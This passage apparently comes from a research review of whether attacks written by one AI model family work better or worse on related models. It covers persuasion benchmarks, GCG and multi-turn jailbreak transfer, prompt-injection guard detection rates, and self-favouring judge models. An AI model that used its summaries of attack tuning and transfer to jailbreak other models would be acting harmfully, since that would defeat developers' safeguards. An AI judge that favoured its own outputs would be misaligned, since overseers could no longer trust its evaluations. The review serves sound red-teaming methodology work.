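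| Family | Observed home rate | Expected, all results | Ratio | Expected, home results left out | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.53% | 3.20% | 1.10 | 2.99% | 1.18 |
| Claude | about 4.3% | 4.88% | 0.88 | about 5.3% | 0.81 |
| Gemini | 14.89% | 13.40% | 1.11 | 10.7% | 1.40 |

(The observed Claude rate follows from the published ratio. The last two columns are a further calculation from the paper's figures, not a result Chen and colleagues report.)

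A ratio of 1.40 is well above one, but it comes from a single generator and three targets, and it has a plausible explanation unrelated to family. Each generator invented its own situations, so its average reflects both how persuasive its players are and how hard its situations are to judge. Even neutral statements got past the targets 6.71% of the time in Gemini's items, compared with 0.34% in GPT's. In some of Gemini's situations, it may be debatable whether the rules call for a roll, and models of every family would then "fail" about equally often.

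Suppose debatable items account for 6 percentage points of the failure rate on Gemini's items. Gemini models resist persuasion better than most, but that doesn't help them on debatable items, so their expected failure rate rises from 10.7% to 13.0% and the ratio of observed to expected failures falls to 1.15. The 6 points are a guess, but the example shows how a difference in difficulty could be mistaken for an own-family effect.

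The ratios could also reflect chance, and Chen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them. The home rate for GPT rests on about 271 failures in 7,680 decisions. If those decisions were independent, sampling error would allow a ratio anywhere from about 0.97 to 1.23. The true range is wider because all five GPT models judged the same items, and those items share only 384 situations. Comparable ratios for DeepSeek and Qwen models, which had no generator of their own in the test, would help. If those ratios also vary between 0.8 and 1.4 from one generator to the next, Gemini's 1.40 is ordinary variation.

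The same-family results also mix a model's own text with text by its relatives. Only one of the five GPT targets wrote the GPT items. If models react only to their own text, averaging across all five targets would shrink the effect to about a fifth of its size. The results are still suitable for judging the advice about families, but CoC-Seduce is a weak test of whether self-recognition affects attacks.

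The test is also narrow, since none of the items involves a harmful request and a failure is a wrong ruling in a game. Chen and colleagues make no claims about attackers who optimise their text or adapt to the target. A planted email is meant to give the target a new task, whereas a persuasive player only argues about the current one. Model family might matter in one case and not the other.

CoC-Seduce is good evidence against a large own-family effect in this kind of persuasion. The highest estimate of the effect for any family is a factor of 1.4, while replacing GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the generator multiplied the average failure rate by 8.

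### Recognisable styles made little difference

The three generators wrote differently, so similar writing doesn't explain the lack of a clear effect. Claude's authority statements averaged 52.7 tokens, compared with 23.3 for GPT's and 27.9 for Gemini's, and its pseudo-logic statements were about twice as long as those of either other model. Claude also used far more em dashes and tended to use words such as "scientifically" and "biomechanically". Gemini tended to use words for physical detail, such as "thermal" and "alkaline", while GPT's vocabulary had no obvious distinguishing features.

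Claude's items fooled Claude models slightly less often than expected, while GPT's and Gemini's items fooled models from their own families slightly more often than expected, so the differences had no consistent direction. A reader could often identify Claude's items by length alone, but Chen and colleagues didn't ask the targets who had written the items, so the targets may not have recognised their own family's style.

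Longer attacks weren't more successful either. Claude's authority and pseudo-logic statements were nearly twice as long as Gemini's, but its items overall succeeded about half as often.

To separate style from difficulty, a researcher would have to keep the situations fixed and change only the author. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, includes an experiment of this kind. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote new attacks for 96 attack scenarios, with the target held fixed. The paper reports how often a separate guard model detected the attacks, not how often they fooled the target. The guard, which had been trained on attacks by two Claude models, caught 99.2% of Claude-written attacks and 85.5% of those by GPT-5.4-mini.

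*AgentRedBench* treats this as evidence that the guard responds to an attack's content rather than its author's style. That seems mostly right, since the guard caught the large majority of attacks from models whose attacks it hadn't been trained on. But it missed 14.5% of the GPT-written attacks and only 0.8% of the Claude-written ones, a big difference for a security filter. Part of the gap could come from the scenarios, because the Claude figure is the guard's headline result and may cover a different set. If the rest comes from which model wrote the attacks, the cause is that the guard was trained on Claude's attacks, not that it shares a family with any generator. A team that tests such a guard only with the generator that supplied its training data would overestimate the protection.

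### Other studies that cross attackers with targets

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, including many in which both models came from the same family, such as Qwen2.5. They explain the results by the difference in general capability between attacker and target, and don't analyse whether same-family pairs give different results from other pairs.

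Their design would also make a modest family effect hard to see. They scored each pair by the most successful of four attack methods, with up to 25 tries per request, so differences would be small wherever attacks nearly always work. They had also fine-tuned the attackers not to refuse, which may have changed their usual style. Targets also differed in ways that capability doesn't explain. The early Llama models were unusually hard for all attackers to break, so a low success rate for one Llama model against another would be weak evidence of a family effect.

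In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) had four models converse with nine targets to try to get harmful answers to 70 requests. The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, and each had a target from its own family. Three of those targets were among the easiest to break. DeepSeek-V3 gave a maximally harmful answer to at least one attacker on 90% of the requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B each did so on 71.43%. Claude 4 Sonnet, which faced no attacker from its own family, did so on 2.86%.

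The Qwen figures show that this pattern need not be an own-family effect. Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker that often revealed its strategy or lost track of its role. It got a maximally harmful answer from any target on only 9 of the 70 requests. As a target, Qwen3 30B gave such answers on 50 requests, so on at least 41 of those, only attackers from other families succeeded. Qwen3 30B was easy to break, and attacks from Qwen3 235B can explain little of its total. A proper normalisation would need the success rate for each pair of attacker and target, as in CoC-Seduce, but the main text of this study gives only totals by attacker and by target.

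The same caution applies to milder forms of persuasion. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) measured how much models changed one another's beliefs, and many of the largest changes in its table occurred when Phi-3 was the listener. If Phi-3 is also easily swayed by its own arguments, that is little evidence of a special weakness to its own style.

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) measures family bias directly, though in a test of ability. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models each generated a version of a reasoning benchmark. For each version, the researchers subtracted the average accuracy of all other models from that of the generator's own family. The difference was −0.53 for GPT, −0.24 for Gemini and 2.00 for Claude, which they considered close to zero.

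Subtracting scores within a single version controls for that version's difficulty, but not for some families being better at the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy on both GPT's and Gemini's versions, so Claude's positive score may just reflect a strong model. A Llama model had the highest accuracy on Claude's own version, which is slight evidence against Claude doing better on its own version. But that is only one top score, and solving a puzzle differs from resisting an attack.

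### Attacks tuned on a relative of the target

Clear family effects appear when an attacker tunes an attack on one model and then tries it on others. GCG, for example, uses a model's internal gradients to search for a string of tokens, often gibberish, that makes the model comply. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports results for GCG strings tuned on Qwen3-4B. Strings tuned separately for each task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B itself, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A single string tuned for all tasks succeeded 47.5%, 36.0% and 7.7% of the time on the same three models, in that order. Most other models outside the Qwen family resisted both kinds of string.

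These figures can't be normalised in the same way because all the strings came from one source model, and the other targets might resist GCG strings from any source. *AnchorRep* (2026) is more informative because it tests strings from many source models on many targets. On average, strings transferred better within families than across them. Within families, they transferred best between models with the most similar internal activations (a rank correlation of 0.91).

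Target vulnerability still matters in that table. Strings tuned on Mistral worked on NeuralChat 72% of the time, while strings tuned on NeuralChat worked on Mistral only 25% of the time. Both results involve the same two models, so their relatedness can't explain the difference. "Family" also has a narrower meaning here. NeuralChat is another company's fine-tuned version of Mistral, which is a much closer technical tie than a shared developer.

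Something similar happens with attacks in ordinary language. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attacker that learns by practising whole conversations against a chosen target. After practising on Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded 87.84% of the time against that model and 64.15% against the larger Qwen2.5-72B, but only 43.19% against gpt-oss-20b and 45.28% against Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen2.5-72B may just be an easier target, but a target's general vulnerability can't explain why an attacker that had practised on gpt-oss-20b succeeded against that same model 84.07% of the time, nearly twice the rate of the attacker that had practised on Qwen. The attacker that had practised on gpt-oss-20b also succeeded 75.47% of the time against the larger gpt-oss-120b.

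In all these cases, the relative is the model that the attack was tuned on, which need not be the model that wrote it. An attacker model from another family that is tuned against a Qwen model may learn to exploit weaknesses that other Qwen models share, even if its prose doesn't resemble Qwen's. This is again the difference between direct and transfer attacks, and transfer works better between relatives. A red team could therefore follow the common advice to choose a generator from another family and still produce a test that is unusually hard on one family because of the model it tuned the attacks on. Tuning on several targets at once reduces this problem. In *Not All Turns Matter*, attacks trained that way also worked well against closed models from other families.

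Tuning attacks on one model doesn't always change how well they work on others from its family. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of questions that can lead models to treat users differently by sex, race or religion. In one, a company founder asks for help negotiating a split of the shares, and Grok 4 proposed 40% for a man and an equal third for a woman. GPT-5-mini wrote the questions and repeatedly revised them to get more biased answers from five practice models, including Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers then tested nine other models and found no significant difference between questions from the same "generator family" and the rest. Since GPT-5-mini wrote all the questions, "generator family" evidently means the family of the practice model, so this null result is about tuning,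 not authorship.

The difference from the other studies may come from how aggressively the attacks were tuned. GCG can produce any string that works, however strange, and strange strings probably depend on quirks of the model that produced them. Staab and colleagues' questions had to sound like they came from real users, and people removed the poor ones by hand. The remaining questions mostly described everyday situations that readily evoke stereotypes, and models from many developers have learned the same stereotypes.

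## Is a benchmark fair to the models that helped build it?

A model that helps build a benchmark can score too high or too low on it, depending on its role. If it writes exam questions along with the answer key, it tends to score too high, mostly because it repeats the mistakes it made in the key. If the builders keep only the questions it fails, it scores too low. If it judges the answers, it tends to overrate its own and sometimes those of related models. Much of the evidence comes from tests of ability, and only some of it carries over to attacks.

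### Writing the questions

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each build translation tests. Each model wrote 200 passages in each of Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with comparatively little text to train on. All three models translated the passages into English, and the model that had written a test also scored the translations. Each model came first on its own tests, on average over the four languages.

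The researchers measure self-bias as the average rank a model gets on its own tests minus the average rank it gets on the others'. Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own tests, where 1 is the best possible and 3 the worst, but 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT's. Its self-bias is therefore

$$1.123 - \frac{1.564 + 1.782}{2} \approx -0.55,$$

and the minus sign means that Claude ranks itself better than the other two rank it.

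They tested how much of this comes from writing the passages by keeping each model's passages but scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. They then tested how much comes from judging by having the models score translations of passages written by people.

| The model's job | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the passages only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
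| Judges the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models were significantly more biased when they both wrote and judged than when they only wrote. But Gemini and GPT were more biased when they only judged than when they did both. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the passages differ, but they suggest that judging matters more than writing and that the two effects don't simply add up.

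Bad writing explains part of the writing effect. In Bemba and Aymara, 22.3% of Gemini's passages got stuck repeating the same words, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's. One Aymara passage about mobile phones ends in dozens of repetitions of a single word, which Gemini translated as a coherent remark about various other activities. Models seem to handle their own broken text somewhat better than their competitors do. The writing bias was smaller in each model's 50 most varied passages than in its 50 most repetitive ones, shrinking from −0.24 to −0.17 for Gemini, from −0.30 to −0.20 for GPT, and from −0.21 to slightly above zero for Claude.

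The models showed much less self-bias in English, which all three write well. When the passages were in English and the translations in Bemba or Aymara, self-bias never exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The models also wrote and judged open-ended chatbot questions of the kind people ask on Arena. With English questions, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude and −0.21 for GPT. With Bemba questions, it was −0.39 for Gemini and −0.18 for Claude, but GPT's hardly changed. The finding that every model ranks itself first therefore applies to languages the models write badly. A red team working in English has less reason to worry about self-bias than one testing a target in Bemba.

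### Mistakes in the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied tests with right and wrong answers. They define self-bias as

$$\mathcal{B}(M) = \frac{\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on its own test}}{\text{average accuracy on that test}} - \frac{\text{accuracy of } M \text{ on a human-made test}}{\text{average accuracy on that test}},$$

where the averages are over a fixed group of reference models. If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the group averages 60%, and 70% on the human-made test, where the group also averages 70%, its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00 = 0.10. Dividing by the group's average allows for the difficulty of each test, and subtracting the second ratio allows for how able the model is. Over seven models, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

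The definition assumes that the human-made test measures ability fairly, which it doesn't for models that saw the questions in training. A statistical check for this flagged two of the seven models in mathematics. Their scores on the human-made test were probably inflated, so they seemed to do worse than expected on nearly every generated test, including the ones they generated.

Yuan and colleagues then looked for the sources of the bias by letting each model influence one part of a test at a time:

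| What the model contributed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Language style: it reworded human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain: it chose what to ask about | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels: it wrote the answer key to human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

In the second row, OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators, rewording the questions and supplying the answers. The paper attributes 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong labels. These percentages are shares of the three effects added together, which in mathematics come to 0.137, more than the total bias of 0.103. The effects must overlap, so the percentages are rough, but wrong labels are clearly the largest source of bias.

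A model gains from its own wrong labels because it tends to make the same mistake twice. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15. Model A answers 12 on 80% of tries and 15 on the other 20%, while model B does the reverse. If A writes the key and then takes the test, its answer matches the key with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, although it is right only 20% of the time. With B's key, A would match only 32% of the time. The paper proves that, averaged over a group of $T$ models, labelling one's own test can't lower expected accuracy compared with taking labels from the whole group. If $p_i(y)$ is the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$, the advantage is

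$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i,j,y}\bigl(p_i(y)-p_j(y)\bigr)^2,$$

which is never negative and grows as the models' answers diverge.

The method that gives the paper its name uses several generators. They pool their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and see one another's answers before settling on a key. The researchers then merge the tests, taking more items from some generators than from others. A generator's weight is

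$$w_i \propto \max(0, r_i) + \varepsilon,$$

where $r_i$ is the correlation between the models' scores on generator $i$'s test and their scores on the merged test, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. Because the merged test itself depends on the weights, the calculation repeats until they settle. Across three tasks and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

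Most of the reduction comes from merging the tests. In mathematics, with one of the two generation methods, the changes to topics, wording and keys lowered the bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests then brought it down to 0.022 with equal weights and 0.014 with calculated weights. In language understanding, the same changes lowered the bias from 0.080 to 0.052, and merging with calculated weights brought it down to 0.001. With five generators, each model wrote only a fifth of the merged test's questions, so a bias of 0.10 shrinks to about 0.02.

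A red team can dilute an own-family effect in the same way, by mixing attacks from several generators. Copying the weighting would be riskier, because it favours generators whose tests rank the models in the usual order. A generator that found a weakness the others missed could easily produce an unusual ranking and be given less weight as a result.

### What carries over from exams to attacks

Wrong labels are the largest source of bias, but many attack benchmarks don't use labels from the generator. In the holiday email example, the test is whether the assistant sends the resignation letter, and the generator provides no answer for it to match. Labels do matter if the generator also decides what counts as a failure. In CoC-Seduce, the generators supplied a ruling as the correct answer to each item, and a wrong ruling would probably have favoured the model that wrote it. This is another reason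 it was important that experienced players checked the items.

The remaining factors are style and choice of subject, which together came to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. For attacks, even the direction of the effect could be different. A model that understands its own phrasing better gets a higher score on an exam, but a target that better understands an instruction planted in an inbox might be more likely to carry it out, or more likely to see that it doesn't belong there.

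A model's advantage on test items it helped write mostly disappears when the answer key comes from another source. *SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models know which versions of a software package satisfy a given rule. Models from three families proposed some of the items, others came from official test suites, and two software implementations of the rules supplied the answers. No model did significantly better on its own family's items. Claude Opus, for example, got 90.0% of its own family's items right and 86.9% of those from the other two families. The largest gap was 10 points, for GPT-4.1, with a p-value of about 0.10. But with 60 items in one group and 120 in the other, a gap has to reach roughly 12 points to be significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage.

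*MentalBench* (2026), a benchmark for psychiatric diagnosis, gives more precise figures. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B each generated part of the data and were tested on all three parts. Their scores ranged from about 35% to 60%, but each model's scores differed by less than two points between parts. Subtracting each model's average and each part's average, as in the first worked example of generator strength, leaves own-text effects of −0.02 points for GPT, −0.10 for Gemini and −0.51 for Qwen, so none of the three did better than expected on its own part.

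*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on understanding body movement in video, limits its generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filling in fixed question templates and takes the answers from existing annotations of the videos. Because Gemini is also one of the models under test, *SOMA* adds a second safeguard. Four models try to answer each question without seeing the video, and *SOMA* drops the question if Gemini and at least one other model succeed. This removes questions that Gemini can guess, including any it can guess because it phrased them. However, selecting questions according to one model's answers can create another bias.

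### Filtering out what a model gets right

Suppose model A, a close relative of A, and an unrelated model each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. To make the test harder, the builders keep only the 30 questions that A got wrong. The relative also got 24 of those wrong, and the unrelated model got 15 wrong.

| Model | All 100 questions | The 30 questions A failed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0% |
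| A's relative | 70% | 20% |
| Unrelated model | 70% | 50% |

The three models are equally good, but the filtered test makes A look very weak and its relative look weak. The same happens if the items are attacks and the builders keep only those that worked on A. In the full set, 30% of attacks succeed against each model. In the filtered set, the success rates are 100% for A, 80% for its relative and 50% for the third model. Some of A's disadvantage is due to chance. If its behaviour varies between runs, some of the selected attacks will fail on a second run.

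Benchmark builders began to filter in this way because models were getting too good for existing benchmarks. SWAG (2018) and HellaSwag (2019), two tests of common sense, used models to discard easy questions. For ANLI and AdversarialQA, both from 2020, people wrote questions and saw immediately whether a model answered them incorrectly.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how this affects the model used as the filter. They filtered four existing tests with each of 18 models, all from the generation of BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than today's chatbots. For each filter model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the questions and repeatedly dropped the questions that were easy for the classifiers.

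Filtering with a strong model made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%; guessing among the three possible answers would give about 33%. Nearly every model also dropped several places in the ranking when the test had been filtered with that same model, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which already ranked at the bottom.

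The live method showed the same pattern. Most models scored at about chance on the parts of ANLI that people had written to fool RoBERTa-Large, while RoBERTa-Large itself scored well below chance. Difficulty alone would only reduce a model to guessing, so questions that push it below chance must exploit its particular mistakes. Phang and colleagues call this evidence tentative because only two of their models had been used as the opponent in such a project.

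Filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of those questions are difficult, but others are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key. An attack benchmark would have a similar problem if its builders kept every attack a judge marked as successful, because they would also keep failed attacks that the judge had mislabelled.

### Selecting attacks on some models and testing others

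The 2021 study covers ability tests, and mostly the effect of a filter on the same model. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) provide evidence about attacks and related models. They took 200 harmful requests from an existing benchmark and ran published attack methods against four small development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. They kept the 500 resulting prompts that worked on the most development models, then tested them on models that they had not used to build the set.

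The selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten models that were not used to select them. A random selection from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and the original requests without any attack succeeded 18.4% of the time. Selecting prompts that work on several models also makes a benchmark much harder for models outside the selection.

In a larger comparison, 10 of 13 held-out models failed more often than the development models did on average. This may seem to rule out a selection effect, but it doesn't, because the development models include Llama 2 7B, which is very cautious and often refuses even harmless requests. A better test is to rebuild the benchmark without one family and see whether held-out models from that family do better:

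| Held-out model | Family removed from development | Attack success before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| Llama3-8B-RR | Llama | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma | 90.2% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Gemma | 97.4% | 96.8% |

Zhang and colleagues see no evidence of significant bias here, and the changes are small. All four are in the direction expected from a selection effect, but the researchers also found that attacks generally get weaker when fewer development models take part in the selection, so removing any family should lower success rates somewhat. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how much the rates fell for models from other families. Three of the four models also fail so often that having a relative in development could hardly raise the success rate of attacks on them. For the fourth, Llama3-8B-RR, the number of successful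 prompts fell from 35 to 28 out of 500, which could easily be chance.

The ranking of the ten models is more reassuring. Removing the Llama family from development reversed the order of three of the 45 pairs of models, and removing either Gemma or OLMo reversed two. Rebuilding the benchmark without any of its original prompts reversed four, so leaving out a family changed the ranking no more than rebuilding did.

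Gibberish strings, by contrast, transfer noticeably better within a family. Zhang and colleagues used only attack methods that produce readable text, and favoured prompts that worked on several models from three families, which should weed out prompts that depend on one family's quirks. A red team that selects attacks by testing them on a single model may not get the same result.

### Judging the answers

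A judge can also favour models other than itself. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied "student" models, which learn from another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against one another.

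The leakage score compares the win rate that a judge gives its own student with the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. If two students are equally good, but each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%, each student's average is 50%. Since 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the score is 20%. The measured scores were between 16% and 28% for GPT-4o against Gemini and for Llama against Gemini, but close to zero for GPT-4o against Llama, so the bias depends on the pair of models.

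For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher is itself a student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same developer and series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same developer, older series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

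Judges were thus more biased toward models trained on their answers than toward models from the same developer. This matters for red teams that choose a judge by its developer, because a judge may be lenient toward a target trained on its answers even when the two count as different families. The last row may understate the effect of a shared developer, though, because the older judges are also weaker, and a judge that chooses more randomly will show less bias.

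The judges favoured answers from their own students, but when asked to identify those answers, they did no better than chance. A small classifier trained for the purpose could tell the three sets of students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry recognisable traces of the teacher. The bias shrank when another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, with the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini falling from 17.5% to 9.0%. This makes it more plausible that the judges St. Amand and colleagues fine-tuned could have learned to favour a style without being able to identify its author.

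Prompting GPT-4 to judge its students fairly didn't reduce its bias towards them. On a separate set of answers that people had already compared, a measure of how far its errors favoured those students was 17.8 without the prompt and 18.3 with it. Rewriting the answers didn't help on this set either, but adjusting GPT-4's scores using some held-out examples lowered the measure to 7.3.

### When a judge is right to prefer itself

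A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines this using mathematics, factual and programming questions, whose answers can be checked. Each of eleven judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, and the researchers looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

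When strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics question, that answer was correct 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose that in 100 cases where only one of the two answers is correct, the judge's own answer is correct in 95 and wrong in 5. If it chooses its own answer in 94 of the 95 and in 4 of the 5, then about 96% of its choices in its own favour are correct, but it still chooses its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong.

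Those wrong choices may come from repeated mistakes rather than favouritism. A model that makes an algebra mistake when answering may well make it again when judging, and it would then prefer the same wrong answer from any other model. This is the same problem as the wrong answer keys, and it may explain why judges made such choices less often when they wrote out their reasoning first.

The repeated mistake could also affect red teaming, where the judge assesses harm instead of mathematics. A model that fails to recognize why a request is dangerous may comply as the target and then, as the judge, rate its own reply harmless. The measured attack success rate would then be too low on the requests where the target is weakest. None of these experiments tested this, but it is a better reason to choose a judge from another model family than the risk that a judge will favor its own output.

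### Separating bias from quality statistically

Most answers can't be checked as easily as a sum. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore used human ratings as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three people rated each answer on up to six qualities such as completeness, and the same nine models rated the answers too. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

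$$\text{judge's rating} = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{relative's answer}] + \text{error}.$$

Here $S$ is the human rating, $\delta_j$ is how lenient judge $j$ is towards everyone, and $\beta_j$ is how closely it follows the human ratings. The terms in brackets are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the bonus a judge gives itself and $\lambda_j$ is the bonus it gives other models in its family. In the paper's illustration, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.25. If people rate the judge's own answer and another model's answer at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40.

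Leaving out either correction would give misleading results. Without $S$, a judge that writes better answers than its rivals would look biased for rating its own answers higher. Without $\delta_j$, a judge that rates every model generously would look biased when its ratings of its own answers were compared with human ratings.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated themselves too favourably, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B rated itself too harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models. Average ratings mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, about the size of the bias.

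The method depends on accurate human ratings. If people overlook a real difference in quality that the judge detects, the regression will count it as bias. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, but most ratings were high, so much of that agreement could be chance. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. The regression also assumes that people and judges prefer the same styles. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with model ratings in place of the human ones, and separately controlled for answer length, and got similar results both times.

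*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), however, examined which models' texts other models choose and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own. If models of every family favor machine-written text about equally, using a judge from another family won't remove that preference. A red team can check its judge directly by having people label some of the target's replies as harmful or harmless, then seeing whether the judge misses more of the harmful ones when the target comes from its own family.

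## What makes a model a good source of attacks?

A generator from another family is of little use if its attacks rarely work. Their success depends on how capable the generator is, whether it will write attacks at all, how varied the attacks are and how well they suit the target. Switching families usually changes these factors too, and some of them matter more than any own-family effect measured so far.

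### The capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues give the most detailed account of how an attacker model's capability affects its success. They had 22 open-weight models attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rate across the targets rose almost linearly with its exam score.

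Against any one target, success depended on the gap between the two models. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the gap and the fitted curve are

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t),\qquad \mathrm{logit}(\text{attack success rate}) = k\,\delta + b,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 89% to 99% counts as 2.5 and a rise from 20% to 30% as only 0.5. The constant $b$ sets how often an equally capable attacker succeeds, and $k$ sets how fast success changes with the gap. Each target has its own $k$ and $b$, partly because developers put different amounts of work into safety training.

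Llama 3.1 70B, for example, scores 59% on the exam, and its fitted values are $k=1.65$ and $b=1.52$. Suppose the attacker is Mixtral 8x7B, which scores 40%. Then

$$\delta = \ln\frac{0.40}{0.60}-\ln\frac{0.59}{0.41}\approx -0.77,\qquad 1.65\times(-0.77)+1.52\approx 0.25,$$

and a logit of 0.25 is a success rate of 56%. The same calculation for other attackers gives:

| Attacker on Llama 3.1 70B | Exam score | Gap | Predicted success |
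|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62% | 0.13 | 85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 0.00 | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40% | −0.77 | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15% | −2.10 | 13% |

(These are readings of the curve, not measured results. They are high because an attack counts as a success if any of up to 25 tries works.)

If a red team replaced Llama 3.3 70B with Mixtral to avoid using an attacker from the target's own family, its success rate would fall from 82% to 56%. The curve predicts this entire drop from capability, but the team might conclude that Llama models are especially vulnerable to attacks from other Llama models. Switching to Qwen2.5 72B would have changed the family without weakening the attacker, though the weakest attacker in the table is also a Qwen model.

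Panfilov and colleagues also found that the best result any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's 62%, and steeply above that. This excludes four early Llama models that were unusually hard to break. When the target was far ahead, with a gap below −3.5, success rates stayed under 20%. For an individual target, though, predicted success does not drop abruptly when the two models are equal. Against Llama 3.1 70B, it falls to one half at a gap of −0.92, which corresponds to an attacker that scores only 36%.

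The curve for one target is a poor guide to another. To forecast how future models will fare, the paper uses a single median line with $k=1.73$ and $b=-0.79$, which gives an equally capable attacker a 31% success rate. This is hard to reconcile with the separate fits for each target. Without the four early Llama models, $b$ is positive for 19 of the 23 targets in the paper's table, so an equally capable attacker should succeed against most of them more than half the time.

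When a developer is red teaming a model that is well ahead of its rivals, the only generators of similar capability are the model itself and its close relatives. Choosing a generator from another family then means accepting weaker attacks.

### Why a more capable model can write weaker attacks

Exam scores are only a proxy for attacking skill. Attackers' success rates correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than with those in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasiveness may explain this, but exams don't measure it directly.

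In CoC-Seduce, the highly capable GPT-5.4 wrote the weakest attacks, though this was partly because its situations were easier to judge. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger generators don't necessarily produce harder attacks.

The two results are compatible. Panfilov and colleagues' attackers scored from 15% to 62% on the exam, and the weakest could hardly do the task. If an attacker's output didn't fit the required template, the attempt counted as a failure. All three generators in CoC-Seduce could easily write a plausible player statement, so differences in their exam scores probably mattered less than how each one interpreted the assignment.

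The attackers also differed in whether they got feedback. In three of the four methods that Panfilov and colleagues used, the attacker saw the target's reply and tried again. The CoC-Seduce generators wrote their statements without feedback. A more capable model may be better at learning from a failed attempt. If so, capability would matter more when choosing an auditor than when choosing a model to write a fixed benchmark.

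### Generators that refuse
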